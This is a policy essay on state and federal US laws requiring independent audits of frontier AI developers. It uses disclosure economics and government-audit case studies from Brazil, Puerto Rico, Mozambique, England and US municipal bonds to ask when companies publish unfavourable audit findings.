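Trade groups opposed Illinois SB 315 both before and after it passed. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), testimony to a House committee in May, urged legislators to reject the bill or at least remove the audits. After the bill passed, NetChoice asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto it or strike only the audit clause. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) also asked for a veto. None of the largest developers did so under their own names, as far as the public record of the debate shows. The Chamber of Progress also wrote against the bill, and WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that the group lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners. That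 doesn't establish Google's own view, and NetChoice states that its letters do not necessarily represent its members.

The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it unanimously. Pritzker signed it on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Developer support alone may not explain why the audit clause survived, since Anthropic also supported SB 53 and California's clause was still dropped. OpenAI's support was new, and the political climate had also changed. In April 2026, Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. One successful bill isn't enough to tell which of these factors mattered most.

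### OpenAI and the federal bill

At a meeting with lawmakers in Washington in September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement that an independent organisation judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The requirement is stricter than the Illinois audit, and this was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment.

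A spokesperson added that OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill. It is unclear from the comments CBS News reported whether OpenAI accepts publication of the assessor's report, review of redactions by officials, or daily fines. A company could want an outside assessor and still want the report to go only to the government.

### Who opposes publication?

Trade groups have taken the clearest position. They oppose any audit mandate, at least until qualified auditors and agreed standards exist. CCIA called the Illinois requirement premature. NetChoice said the problem was more fundamental than timing, because the bill did nothing to create the missing standards. Both suggested that Illinois study whether auditing was feasible before requiring it.

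No developer is on record in these debates as supporting audits but opposing publication of the findings. The veto requests from CCIA and NetChoice did not mention the duty to publish either. The closest thing to an open objection came from the California Chamber of Commerce, but it concerned companies' safety plans rather than audit findings. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the Chamber argued that no disclosure would be better than redactions that needed explaining.

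Support for publication is also mostly implicit. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a bill that requires it, but in the statement Moore quotes, OpenAI welcomed clear rules on "safety, transparency, incident reporting, and accountability" without mentioning audit reports. Outside the legislative debate, Anthropic has gone further by promising that its embedded evaluators may publish without its editorial control, subject to redaction.

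The lack of open opposition may mean that developers find publication tolerable because they can redact. Developers that dislike publication may also prefer to attack the audit, since calling the standards unready sounds better than admitting they don't want the findings read. It would be a mistake to treat the lack of open opposition as consent, because we can't tell from the public statements which explanation is right.

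No developer has openly called for publishing findings while removing penalties, but the penalties did fall sharply. California cut its maximum from $10 million in an early draft to $1 million. New York cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Companies may find a duty to publish much easier to support when the fines for ignoring it are lower.

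Support for a federal rule is much more open. OpenAI and Anthropic both want one but supported the Illinois bill in the meantime. OpenAI said the state laws were helping to create a de facto national approach. Other groups use the same preference as a reason to stop states from acting at all.

### What companies have done

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. It still has to comply with the AI Act, but must show that it does by other means. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers external evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code.

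CSIS reports that while the code was being drafted, industry argued that requiring external evaluation went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped write the code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text requires external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified ones.

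In the United States, opponents of state AI laws have built up large political funds. One super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), Leading the Future, has more than $100 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Lapowsky names Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as funders. In December 2025 the group ran an advertisement against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who introduced the RAISE Act and was then running for Congress, criticizing the act for "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules". Meta launched its own super PAC to resist regulation.

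One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that Leading the Future had scared Hochul into her rewrite. The guess may be right, but there's no good evidence for it. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions, and Bores had recently raised $250,000 for her at a fundraiser. The spending complicates OpenAI's position, since the company's president helped fund a campaign against one state's AI law a few months before the company endorsed another's.

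Compliance with SB 53 is harder to judge. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. An auditor with access to the company's records and staff could have examined that defence, but SB 53 doesn't require an audit.

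Without audits, enforcement depends largely on whistleblowers and incident reports, as Transformer observed when legislators removed the audit clause. The standard for compliance is also unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published ten months after SB 53 took effect, still treats how detailed frameworks should be as a choice for California to make. A lack of penalties so far would therefore be weak evidence that companies had published everything they should.

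### The case against the mandates

The trade groups mainly argue that frontier AI auditing isn't yet a profession. The Illinois act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and NetChoice says that none exist for frontier model safety. The Consumer Technology Association adds that there are too few qualified auditors. A developer could therefore face a penalty of up to $3 million for failing to obtain an audit that nobody can properly define. The public could also be worse off if a weak auditor published a clean report and readers trusted it.

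Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to Capitol News Illinois. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, adds that the duties don't start until 2028 and that the law will create demand for auditors and standards. It also notes that checking whether a company followed its own framework is a fairly modest task. These arguments are mostly persuasive, though the first reports may well be poor. Delaying the requirement would not obviously help, because few firms will invest in auditing skills that nobody has to pay for.

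NetChoice made a better point about vague language. An auditor can't say whether a company maintained "meaningful" human oversight if nobody has defined the word. But much of the vagueness is in the companies' own frameworks, which is a reason to require clearer promises. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives the example of "we may also solicit external expert input", a promise no auditor could show a company had broken.

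Cost matters most for small companies. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network told Illinois senators that startups with few or no lawyers would have to spend scarce capital on compliance. But the act applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $5 million audit would cost them less than 1% of that revenue. Kudon replied that $500 million is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. That is true, but a company with that much revenue can afford lawyers. His argument was stronger against the original RAISE Act, which set its threshold by training spending and could have covered a company with almost no revenue.

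Security and trade secrets give companies a stronger reason to resist publication itself. A detailed account of how a developer protects its model weights could help someone steal them, and the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The California Chamber's complaint has some logic, because even a redaction can reveal something if the company has to explain it. But without explanations, readers can't tell whether a company removed something to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment. SB 1047 offered a reasonable compromise by letting the attorney general read the full report while competitors and attackers saw only the redacted one. A developer worried only about secrets should have little objection to that, provided the state can keep the full report confidential.

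Finally, companies complain about conflicting state rules. Kudon said that the Illinois audit broke an understanding that three states would all follow the same framework. If every state wrote its own audit standard, a developer might have to pay for dozens of overlapping reports and explain why their findings differed. So far the conflict is small. Cooley considers a single compliance programme for California and New York feasible, and a company can meet the Illinois audit duty without breaking either state's law. A single federal audit would be simpler, but Wiener told the California committee that he didn't expect Congress to act soon, since it had never passed even a basic data privacy law.

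## When would a company publish bad findings without being forced?

Economists have argued since 1981 that a company will often publish bad news about itself even when no law requires it. If outsiders know that the company has a finding, they will take silence as a sign that the finding is bad, so all but the worst companies do better by publishing. Economists call this unraveling. It probably doesn't work well for AI developers. If it did, a duty to publish audit findings would add little. The reasons it fails suggest how the law could make silence harder to sustain.

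### Why silence looks like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes holding between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number, but he can be vague or say nothing. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. The seller anticipates this, so he gives the true number.

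The same reasoning applies to audits. Suppose 100 companies have each been audited and given a score, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone knows the audits took place. (Real audits don't produce a single score.) Each company wants outsiders to believe its score is as high as possible. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that every company scored the average, 50. Companies that scored above 50 would look better if they published, so they do. The companies still silent now average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only a company that scored 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. A company that scored 10 publishes its terrible result because outsiders would otherwise assume something worse.

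The argument requires that companies can't lie, that publishing and checking the result cost almost nothing, and that outsiders know the company has the result. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) makes explicit that outsiders must also be able to check whether the company has reported everything it knows. In the paper's model, a salesman with several pieces of data about a product reveals everything relevant if the buyer can detect that he has held something back.

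Milgrom found that if a buyer can take in only some of the data, the salesman can report just the most favourable pieces. Readers of a long system card are in much the same position, and so is anyone in Illinois who reads only the developer's summary of an audit. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that the lead assessor certify that nothing material is missing would help, at least for officials who see the whole report.

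### When publishing is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the argument, such as the expense of verifying the information or the harm done when competitors learn from it. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a simple version of the model, in which a company publishes only if its true value, minus the cost, is at least the value outsiders would assume if it stayed silent.

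Suppose publishing hurts a company as much as losing 10 points from its perceived score. Let T be the score at which a company is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. The silent companies have scores from 0 to T, so they average T/2. A company that scored T gets T − 10 if it publishes and T/2 if it doesn't. Setting these equal gives T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20.

Companies scoring below 20 therefore stay silent, and outsiders correctly assume that they scored 10 on average. When scores are evenly spread, the threshold is twice the cost of publishing, so no company has a reason to publish once that cost reaches 50 points.

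Smith notes that critics often object to the model's assumption that a company loses the same amount by publishing, whatever it has to reveal. That assumption is unrealistic for audits, because a report of serious failures could help a regulator or someone suing the company. Suppose a company loses 20 points by publishing if it scores below 40, and 10 points otherwise. Then every company below 40 stays silent, and those are the companies whose findings the public most needs to see.

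A company also has less reason to publish a vague audit than a precise one. Verrecchia later showed that when disclosure has a fixed cost, companies withhold less if their information is more precise, because withholding it then harms them more (Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

Another result from Smith may help explain why developers negotiate confidentiality before an evaluation starts. Disclosure doesn't change outsiders' average estimate of companies, since good news about one offsets bad news about another. In the example, that average is 50 whether or not anyone publishes. But 80 of the 100 companies give up 10 points each to publish, so a company that doesn't yet know its score would do better to commit to never publishing.

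If a company agreed to confidentiality before it had any idea of the findings, its silence would tell outsiders nothing. A company that uses an exit clause, by contrast, has chosen silence after seeing the findings, which ought to look suspicious. The clause is therefore better for readers than blanket confidentiality. (In practice companies usually have some idea of what an auditor will find, so agreeing to confidentiality in advance is a little suspicious as well.)

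### When outsiders don't know whether there was an audit

Companies sometimes withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt their future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that they can do this because outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information. A manager with nothing to report can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear to have nothing to report.

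Suppose there are 200 companies, of which 100 have had an audit and 100 have not, and outsiders can't tell which are which. Publishing is free. The companies without an audit would have scored 50 on average. Again let T be the score at which an audited company is indifferent. Of the 100 audited companies, T have scores below this level, and they average T/2. The average for all the silent companies is therefore

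(100 × 50 + T × T/2) / (100 + T).

An audited company is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when its own score equals this average. Setting the expression equal to T and rearranging gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so T is about 41. Companies scoring below 41 stay silent, and outsiders assume they scored about 41. A company that scored 5 therefore gets a reputation 36 points better than it deserves, while companies that never had an audit are, as a group, rated lower than they deserve.

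The table gives the score below which audited companies stay silent, depending on how many companies lack an audit and whether publishing is costly.

| Companies without an audit | Publishing is free | Publishing costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 41 | 52 |
| One in 10 | 24 | 35 |
| One in 100 | 9 | 23 |
| None | 0 | 20 |

A law that required every company to have an audit, and required public notice when each audit had taken place, would move companies from the top row to the bottom one. With a publishing cost of 10 points, the share of audited companies that stayed silent would fall from 52% to 20%, even without a duty to publish, because a company could no longer hide a bad result by implying that it had no result.

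However, even a small doubt about whether an audit exists can let companies hide bad results. If only one company in 100 lacks an audit, companies scoring below 9 can still stay silent without penalty. Illinois sets no deadline for delivering the audit, so a developer with a bad draft could truthfully say that the audit wasn't finished. Announcing the start and end dates of each audit would weaken that excuse.

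Readers could also be unsure whether the auditor reached a conclusion. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller publishes when the test shows high quality but stays silent when it shows low quality, and buyers can't tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. An auditor who lacked access to staff or records might well reach no conclusion, so it would help to announce both whether the audit took place and whether the auditor reached a conclusion.

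A company can also hide an embarrassing finding among legitimate redactions, much as a company with bad audit results can hide among companies that have no audits. Requiring companies to explain their redactions helps only if readers have reason to believe the explanations. They would have one if an official who can read the full text checked them.

Without regulation, auditors might preserve the uncertainty. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models a profit-maximising certifier and finds that it does best by leaving some sellers uninformed about their own quality, which reproduces Dye's problem and leads to only partial disclosure. A regulator who wanted as much transparency as possible would prefer a less precise test that more sellers took. This is a good argument for simple audits while they are voluntary. If every large developer has to be audited,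 audits no longer need to be simple to attract them, and Verrecchia's result about precision favours a more thorough audit.

### Are readers suspicious enough?

All these calculations assume that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on whatever the sender had disclosed. The experimenters also asked participants about their beliefs, including what senders expected receivers to do, to check whether senders withheld information by mistake or because they expected it to work.

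Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, nearly all of which they would have disclosed under full unraveling. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld, so they were not simply failing to understand the game.

A modest amount of trust among readers can protect many silent companies. In the example of the 100 audited companies, publication is free and nobody doubts that the audits took place. If half of readers naively assume that a silent company scored 50, and the other half correctly work out the silent companies' average score, a silent company's reputation is the average of the two groups' estimates. The score above which companies publish, T, then solves T = ½ × 50 + ½ × T/2, which gives about 33, compared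 with 0 if there were no naive readers.

Jin and colleagues found excess trust when participants did not get repeated feedback. Laboratory participants can play many rounds and learn the truth after each one, but readers of AI audits will get perhaps one report per developer per year, and they may never learn what a developer withheld. Real readers may also include insurers and investors whose work requires skepticism, so the experiment could overstate the problem for companies that depend on such professionals. A VoxEU column about the experiment concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. A public list of developers whose audits were finished but whose findings were missing would be a cheap way to do that.

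### How well the argument fits AI developers

Grossman's result holds even for a single seller, so the small number of frontier developers is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Buyers judge the seller's silence against what he could have said, not against a competitor's product. But in his example, buyers could see from the size of a box how many apples it might hold. With few developers and almost no published compliance audits, outsiders have little idea what a normal result looks like or how bad the worst might be, which makes it harder for them to know what to infer from silence.

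Comparing reports is a more serious difficulty, because auditors check each developer against its own framework. A company that fell short of demanding promises could gain little from publishing unless readers also studied its competitors' frameworks. Grossman excluded information this hard to interpret from his basic argument, giving the example of a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient would need years of medical training to understand.

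Customers also want different things from an AI model, including safety, low prices, speed and reliability. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, found that when products have several attributes and consumers disagree about which matter, even a high-quality firm may choose not to disclose information when disclosure is free. A developer with a good safety audit may therefore still not want customers to compare its model with others.

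Many customers may not care much about catastrophic risk, which can greatly reduce disclosure. In the earlier example with a publishing cost of 10 points, suppose that customers care only a quarter as much about the audit score. A company at the threshold T now gains (T − T/2)/4 from publishing. Setting this equal to the cost gives T = 80, so the four in five companies that score below 80 stay silent. If customers care only a fifth as much, no company gains from publishing, even one with a perfect score.

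Companies sometimes disclose bad news that these models predict they would hide. Smith reports that managers release unfavourable earnings forecasts more often than the theory can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for delay. AI developers could have similar motives. A company that expects employees or researchers to reveal a failure may prefer to announce it first, and one that wants governments to trust it risks more than lost sales by concealing the failure. These motives are weakest when the finding is unlikely to come out otherwise.

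Most of the people a catastrophe would harm may not be the developer's customers. If a model helped someone carry out a biological attack, the victims might never have used it, so they couldn't have punished the developer beforehand by taking their business elsewhere. Unraveling, in which companies disclose because silence looks like bad news, depends on pressure from people whose opinion affects the company. Even if the victims had correctly read the developer's silence as a sign of danger, the developer would have had little commercial reason to publish. This problem is a stronger argument for a legal duty than the claim that readers are naive, because teaching readers to distrust silence would not solve it.

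## What happened when governments had to publish audits of their own spending?

Voters can remove a mayor who has stolen from the school budget, and rival candidates have a strong incentive to tell them about the theft. The likely victims of an AI catastrophe have no such power over developers. Many governments have published audits of themselves for decades. Their record shows what publication can achieve when readers have power over the audited body, and how officials avoid publishing findings they want to hide.

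### How often governments publish

The main international record is the Open Budget Survey, which the nonprofit International Budget Partnership runs about every two years. Independent researchers check whether each national government has published eight budget documents, including the audit report, in which the national audit office examines the government's year-end accounts. The researchers count an audit report as public only if it was published online within 18 months of the end of the financial year.

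In the 2023 edition, 81 of 125 countries (65%) passed that test, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Unleashing the Potential of Public Audits*. The share is higher among members of the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments that have promised to be more open. The partnership's *Opening Public Budgets* reports that 80% of members publish both the budget proposal and the audit report on time. But members joined voluntarily, so they are a poor guide to how reluctant governments behave.

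Governments have become more open about their plans than about their auditors' conclusions. In the 100 countries that International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey 2023* has tracked since 2012, the number publishing a citizens budget, a plain-language guide that the government itself writes, rose by 41, while the number publishing an audit report on time fell by four. Audit publication probably had less room to improve because most countries already published their reports, and a report may be late because the audit office is understaffed rather than because a minister is reluctant to release it.

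The latest Open Budget Survey, for 2025, covers 82 countries, according to allAfrica. According to the subtitle of its global report, accountability "has not kept pace" with transparency. In Rwanda, for example, the score for audit oversight rose from 50 to 89 out of 100, but parliament's oversight of the budget is still weaker than in 2017. Ukraine has resumed publishing its audit report, according to International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey Ukraine 2025*, and its transparency score has recovered from 38 to 65.

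A government can also influence an audit before it is published by choosing who runs the audit office. Among the 120 countries in both the 2021 and 2023 surveys, the average score for the independence of that appointment fell from 69 to 63. Publication also doesn't oblige anyone to act. According to INTOSAI Journal, most countries keep no record of what the government did about the auditors' recommendations.

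Political competition helps explain why some governments are more open than others about their budgets. *Citizens, legislators, and executive disclosure* (Wehner and de Renzio, 2013) compared 85 countries and found that those with free and fair elections disclosed more. Governments that depend on oil or mineral revenue tend to disclose less, but elections weakened that effect. Among democracies, those with more competition between parties in the legislature disclosed more (OpenGlobalRights, *Open budgets, open politics?*). The usual explanation is that opposition parties want to check what the government spends, and that a governing party that expects to lose office will want to do the same later.

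The 85-country comparison suggests that when elections are competitive, the demand for openness usually outweighs a government's incentive to hide a bad audit. That incentive may itself be stronger in a tight race, because the government has more to lose. But the comparison measures openness about the whole budget, not audit reports in particular, and countries with competitive elections differ from others in many ways that could also make them more open.

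Evidence on what publication achieves has the same weakness. *The Impacts of Fiscal Openness*, by de Renzio and Wehner, reviewed 38 studies published between 1991 and early 2015. Openness usually went along with better budgets and better government, but only a handful of the studies convincingly showed that it was the cause. Some of the most convincing evidence comes from Brazil, where a lottery decided which towns the auditors visited.

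### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began auditing how randomly chosen municipalities had spent federal money. Officials drew the names from all municipalities with fewer than 450,000 inhabitants, alongside the national lottery and in front of journalists and party representatives. The federal comptroller's office sent 10 to 15 auditors to each selected municipality for about ten days. They checked the accounts, inspected building work and took complaints from residents.

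In São Francisco do Conde, in the state of Bahia, auditors found that the municipality had paid R$5 million for a nine-kilometre road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor had no construction experience and had paid another firm R$1.8 million to do the work. It later emerged that the contractor had given the mayor and his family an apartment worth R$600,000.

The comptroller's office sent its detailed reports to public prosecutors, the federal audit court and the municipal legislature. It also posted a summary online and gave it to the media. The federal government was publishing findings about a municipal government, so it didn't need the mayor's cooperation. Under the Illinois act, by contrast, the public depends on the developer to release the report.

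Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), used the lottery to study the municipal elections of October 2004. For each report, they counted the violations that pointed to corruption, meaning rigged procurement, diverted funds or inflated invoices. They then compared 205 mayors whose municipalities were audited before the election with 168 whose municipalities were audited afterwards, all in their first term and eligible to run again. Because the lottery set the audit dates, they could compare mayors with equally bad records according to whether voters could have read the report before the election.

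On average, the audits had no clear effect on whether mayors were re-elected. Mayors audited before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win again, but the margin of error ranged from a 14-point fall to a 7-point rise.

The average combined two opposite effects. Where auditors had reported two corrupt violations, an audit before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, from a base of about 41%. Three violations cut it by almost 14 points. Mayors with clean reports tended to gain. Ferraz and Finan concluded that voters already assumed some corruption, so they punished only mayors who were more corrupt than expected.

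Local radio increased the effect of both bad and clean audit reports on a mayor's chances of reelection. Newspapers barely reached small Brazilian towns, but about a quarter of the municipalities in the study had an AM station, often with a call-in show where residents complained about public services. In municipalities with one station, a report of two violations lowered the mayor's chances by 11 percentage points instead of 7. A clean report in a municipality with local radio raised them by 17 points.

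Rival candidates spread the findings too. In the small city of Viçosa, the challenger campaigned with pamphlets and a large screen downtown showing what the auditors had found. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the comptroller's office.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to publication rather than to the audit itself. Ferraz and Finan say the ideal experiment would audit every municipality and release the results in a randomly chosen subset, but they considered that unethical and politically impossible. In the actual programme, the auditors' visit, the referral to prosecutors and the public summary came together, so a mayor might have lost votes because the police were asking questions. The radio result is the best reason to think publicity mattered, because radio stations can spread a finding but have no part in making it. The lottery didn't decide which towns had radio stations,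 but Ferraz and Finan found that differences in education, urbanisation, political competition and other characteristics did not explain the pattern.

#### Did later mayors steal less?

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, later tested whether the audits reduced corruption in municipalities as well as leading voters to punish individual mayors. The lottery had by then picked some municipalities more than once, so they compared those that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Corruption was 8% lower in those audited before.

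An earlier audit also made later legal action over corruption about 20% more likely. To find out which threat had changed the mayors' behaviour, the economists modelled how a mayor weighs the gains from stealing against losses at the polls and losses elsewhere, mainly in court. They estimated that most of the reduction in corruption came from mayors' fear of losses outside elections.

This result suggests that publication may not work mainly by informing the public. If mayors mostly feared prosecution, a confidential report to prosecutors might have had much of the same effect. But the study can't show that, because the comptroller's office published a summary of every audit, leaving no secretly audited municipalities for comparison. Publicity may also have made it harder for prosecutors to drop a case. The split between electoral and legal fears also depends on the model's assumptions in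 a way that the 8% figure does not.

### Puerto Rico's fading effect

In Puerto Rico, the comptroller's office audits every municipality in turn and publishes the reports. Some reports happen to come out shortly before an election and others after it. Because every municipality gets an audit, comparing the two groups comes closer than the Brazilian studies to isolating the effect of when the public learns the findings.

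Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, found much less corruption in municipalities whose audit reports came out before an election. An earlier version of the paper put the difference at about 67%. Mayors who expected voters to read about them soon apparently behaved better, and voters re-elected them at higher rates.

The improvement didn't last. In later years, auditors found those municipalities no less corrupt than the others. The economists concluded that the well-timed reports had helped voters choose politicians who responded to scrutiny, rather than politicians who were honest without it. Once the next report was no longer due shortly before an election, the same mayors had less reason to avoid corruption.

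The effect was much larger in Puerto Rico than in Brazil, perhaps because the studies measured different things. The Puerto Rican figure reflects mayors behaving well because they expected a report before the election, while the Brazilian figure reflects the effect that remained years after an audit. The Puerto Rican study compares early publication with late publication, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the comptroller had kept the reports secret. Still, it suggests that mayors respond more to a report they expect than to one already published.

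### Mozambique's hidden debts

The Brazilian and Puerto Rican auditors worked for governments that wanted the audits. In Mozambique, foreign lenders demanded an audit of the government itself.

In 2013 and 2014, three state-backed companies in Mozambique, ProIndicus, EMATUM and MAM, borrowed about $2 billion, officially for coastal security, tuna fishing and shipyards. The government guaranteed the loans without parliament's approval and concealed more than $1 billion of the debt from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). When the hidden loans came to light in April 2016, the IMF and other donors suspended their support and wanted an independent audit before they would consider resuming it. Mozambique's attorney general hired the investigations firm Kroll to do the audit, and Sweden paid for it.

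Kroll could request documents but not seize them. The state security service, which had a stake in the companies, withheld information, saying it was classified. The officials and companies involved gave inconsistent accounts of where the money had gone, and Kroll could not explain roughly $500 million of EMATUM's spending. It also estimated that the contractor had overcharged by about $700 million for the boats and other equipment.

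In June 2017, the attorney general's office published a summary of Kroll's report, which used labels instead of the names of the people involved. The IMF welcomed the publication but said critical gaps remained in what was known about the use of the money. It did not approve another regular lending programme for Mozambique until 2022.

The lenders got a damaging public document by withholding money from a government that badly needed it, but they did not get an explanation for the missing half-billion. Much more came out once American prosecutors, who could compel witnesses and obtain bank records, took up the case. They alleged in an indictment made public in January 2019 that at least $200 million had gone on bribes and kickbacks. In 2024, a New York jury convicted Manuel Chang, the finance minister who had signed the guarantees.

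Senegal's court of auditors made a similar finding in 2025, that the previous administration had hidden liabilities worth about 25% of GDP, according to International Budget Partnership's *Towards Closing the Debt Accountability Gap*. The opposition had won the presidency the year before, so the new government could publish the finding and blame its predecessor. Mozambique's governing party had stayed in power, so it would have been publishing evidence against its own people.

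Neither scandal is typical, but regular public scrutiny of government borrowing is rare. Of 11 countries in the same study, only Indonesia's national audit office audited the public debt and published the results every year.

### Council audits in England

When English councils failed to publish audited accounts, it was mostly because the audits weren't finished. The law requires every council to publish annual accounts with an outside auditor's opinion. Since the government abolished the Audit Commission in 2015, private firms have done all of this work. Audits fell behind because there were too few qualified auditors, the accounts had grown more complicated, and firms were spending longer on each audit after regulators criticised their earlier work. Some councils also produced their accounts late or badly.

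By the 30 September 2023 deadline, auditors had given opinions on only five of 467 sets of accounts for the financial year 2022–23. Including earlier years, 918 opinions were overdue.

The government responded in 2024 with regulations that set final deadlines, which officials called backstops. Councils had to publish audited accounts for every year up to 2022–23 by 13 December 2024, and for 2023–24 by the end of February 2025. If auditors had not finished, they could issue a disclaimer of opinion, a formal statement that they lacked the evidence to judge whether the accounts were right. Ministers also said they would publish the names of councils and auditors that missed the deadlines.

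The backstops cleared most of the backlog within months, and hundreds of the resulting reports were disclaimers. A council with a disclaimer had complied with the law, but its residents still didn't know whether its accounts were reliable. The head of the National Audit Office also disclaimed his opinion on the 2022–23 accounts for the whole UK public sector, largely because so much of the data from English councils was missing or unaudited.

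The government had a reasonable case. Auditors were working on accounts too old for anyone to use, and each month spent on a 2019 audit delayed a current one. Auditors also still had to comment on whether a council was managing its money properly and issue a public warning about a serious problem, so residents sometimes got useful information even when the accounts were disclaimed. But an auditor who has disclaimed one year's accounts can't rely on the opening figures for the next, and auditors expected to need several years to rebuild confidence in those figures.

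Illinois has the opposite weakness, since its act sets no deadline for the auditor's report. If legislators added one, they would also have to decide what happens when the auditor runs out of time or evidence. Otherwise a developer that was slow to hand over its records could get an inconclusive report instead of a bad one. Readers could not easily tell whether the developer or an overstretched auditor was to blame, just as residents can't tell from a disclaimer alone whether the council or the audit firm was at fault.

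### Reaching American cities through their underwriters

American states, cities and school districts borrow by selling bonds, and investors want to see their audited accounts. Federal regulators can't directly order them to publish those accounts. Congress passed the Tower Amendment in 1975 because states didn't want a federal agency supervising their finances. The amendment bars the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from making state and local issuers file documents with it before a sale. It also bars the industry's own rule-making board from requiring them to give information to investors.

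The SEC could still regulate underwriters, the banks and brokers that buy new bonds from the issuer and resell them to investors. An underwriter is a gatekeeper, a third party whose cooperation the audited body needs. In 1983, a public power agency in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for unfinished nuclear plants, and the SEC concluded that underwriters had not examined the bonds carefully enough. Its Rule 15c2-12, adopted in 1989, requires underwriters to obtain and review the issuer's disclosure document before most bond sales of $1 million or more.

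The SEC extended the rule in 1994 to cover the years after a sale. An underwriter may now take on an offering only if the issuer has promised in writing to publish financial information every year, including audited accounts if it has them, and to announce events such as a missed payment. The issuer must also tell buyers if it has seriously broken any such promise in the past five years. A city may still keep its accounts private, but it will struggle to sell bonds to the public.

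The rule produced many promises to publish, but for years few people checked whether issuers kept them. Issuers filed late or not at all, then told the buyers of their next bonds that they had always complied. Underwriters often took their word. The SEC couldn't punish an issuer just for breaking its promise, because the promise was a contract with bondholders. But securities fraud laws apply to cities as well as companies, so the SEC could act when an issuer made a false statement about its record.

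In March 2014, the SEC offered lenient standard terms to issuers and underwriters that reported such false statements themselves. Underwriters would pay up to $500,000, depending on their size and the offerings involved. Issuers would pay nothing but would have to file the missing documents and adopt proper procedures. Either side of a sale could report a false statement, so a city that kept quiet risked being exposed by its underwriter's report.

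The response showed how widespread the problem had been. By February 2016, 72 underwriters, which together handled about 96% of the market, had settled. That August, the SEC announced settlements with 71 issuers. None of them had to admit wrongdoing.

These figures measure how many firms and issuers came forward, not how much disclosure improved, and there is no similar bond market without the rule for comparison. Still, two decades after the SEC made underwriters responsible for obtaining issuers' promises to disclose, nearly the whole underwriting industry had sold bonds with questionable statements about past disclosure. Underwriters had a duty to ask, but they earned their fees by completing the sale. They became much more careful once the SEC started bringing charges against them.

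The SEC's reliance on underwriters also leaves a gap, because underwriters have leverage only when a city wants to borrow. A city that has sold its bonds and doesn't plan to sell more can let its filings lapse, and the main remedy is for bondholders to sue for the missing documents. The duty to file audited accounts "when and if available" also sets no deadline for finishing them, so an issuer can comply and still publish very late.

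### From governments to companies

The evidence about legal action is the easiest to apply to AI developers, because a prosecutor or attorney general can act on an audit of a company much as on an audit of a town, even if no customer reads it. But the official needs to see the findings. Brazil's prosecutors received the detailed reports, while the public got summaries. The Illinois attorney general may see no more than the public does.

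AI developers have no exact equivalent of voters. Their customers can leave, but they would give up a product they may like, whereas a Brazilian voter lost nothing by choosing another candidate. Investors and insurers may care more about a bad audit, but mainly about findings that could cost them money. Brazilian voters also knew roughly what to expect from a mayor, so they could recognise a report that was worse than usual, while readers of the first AI audits won't have that basis for comparison.

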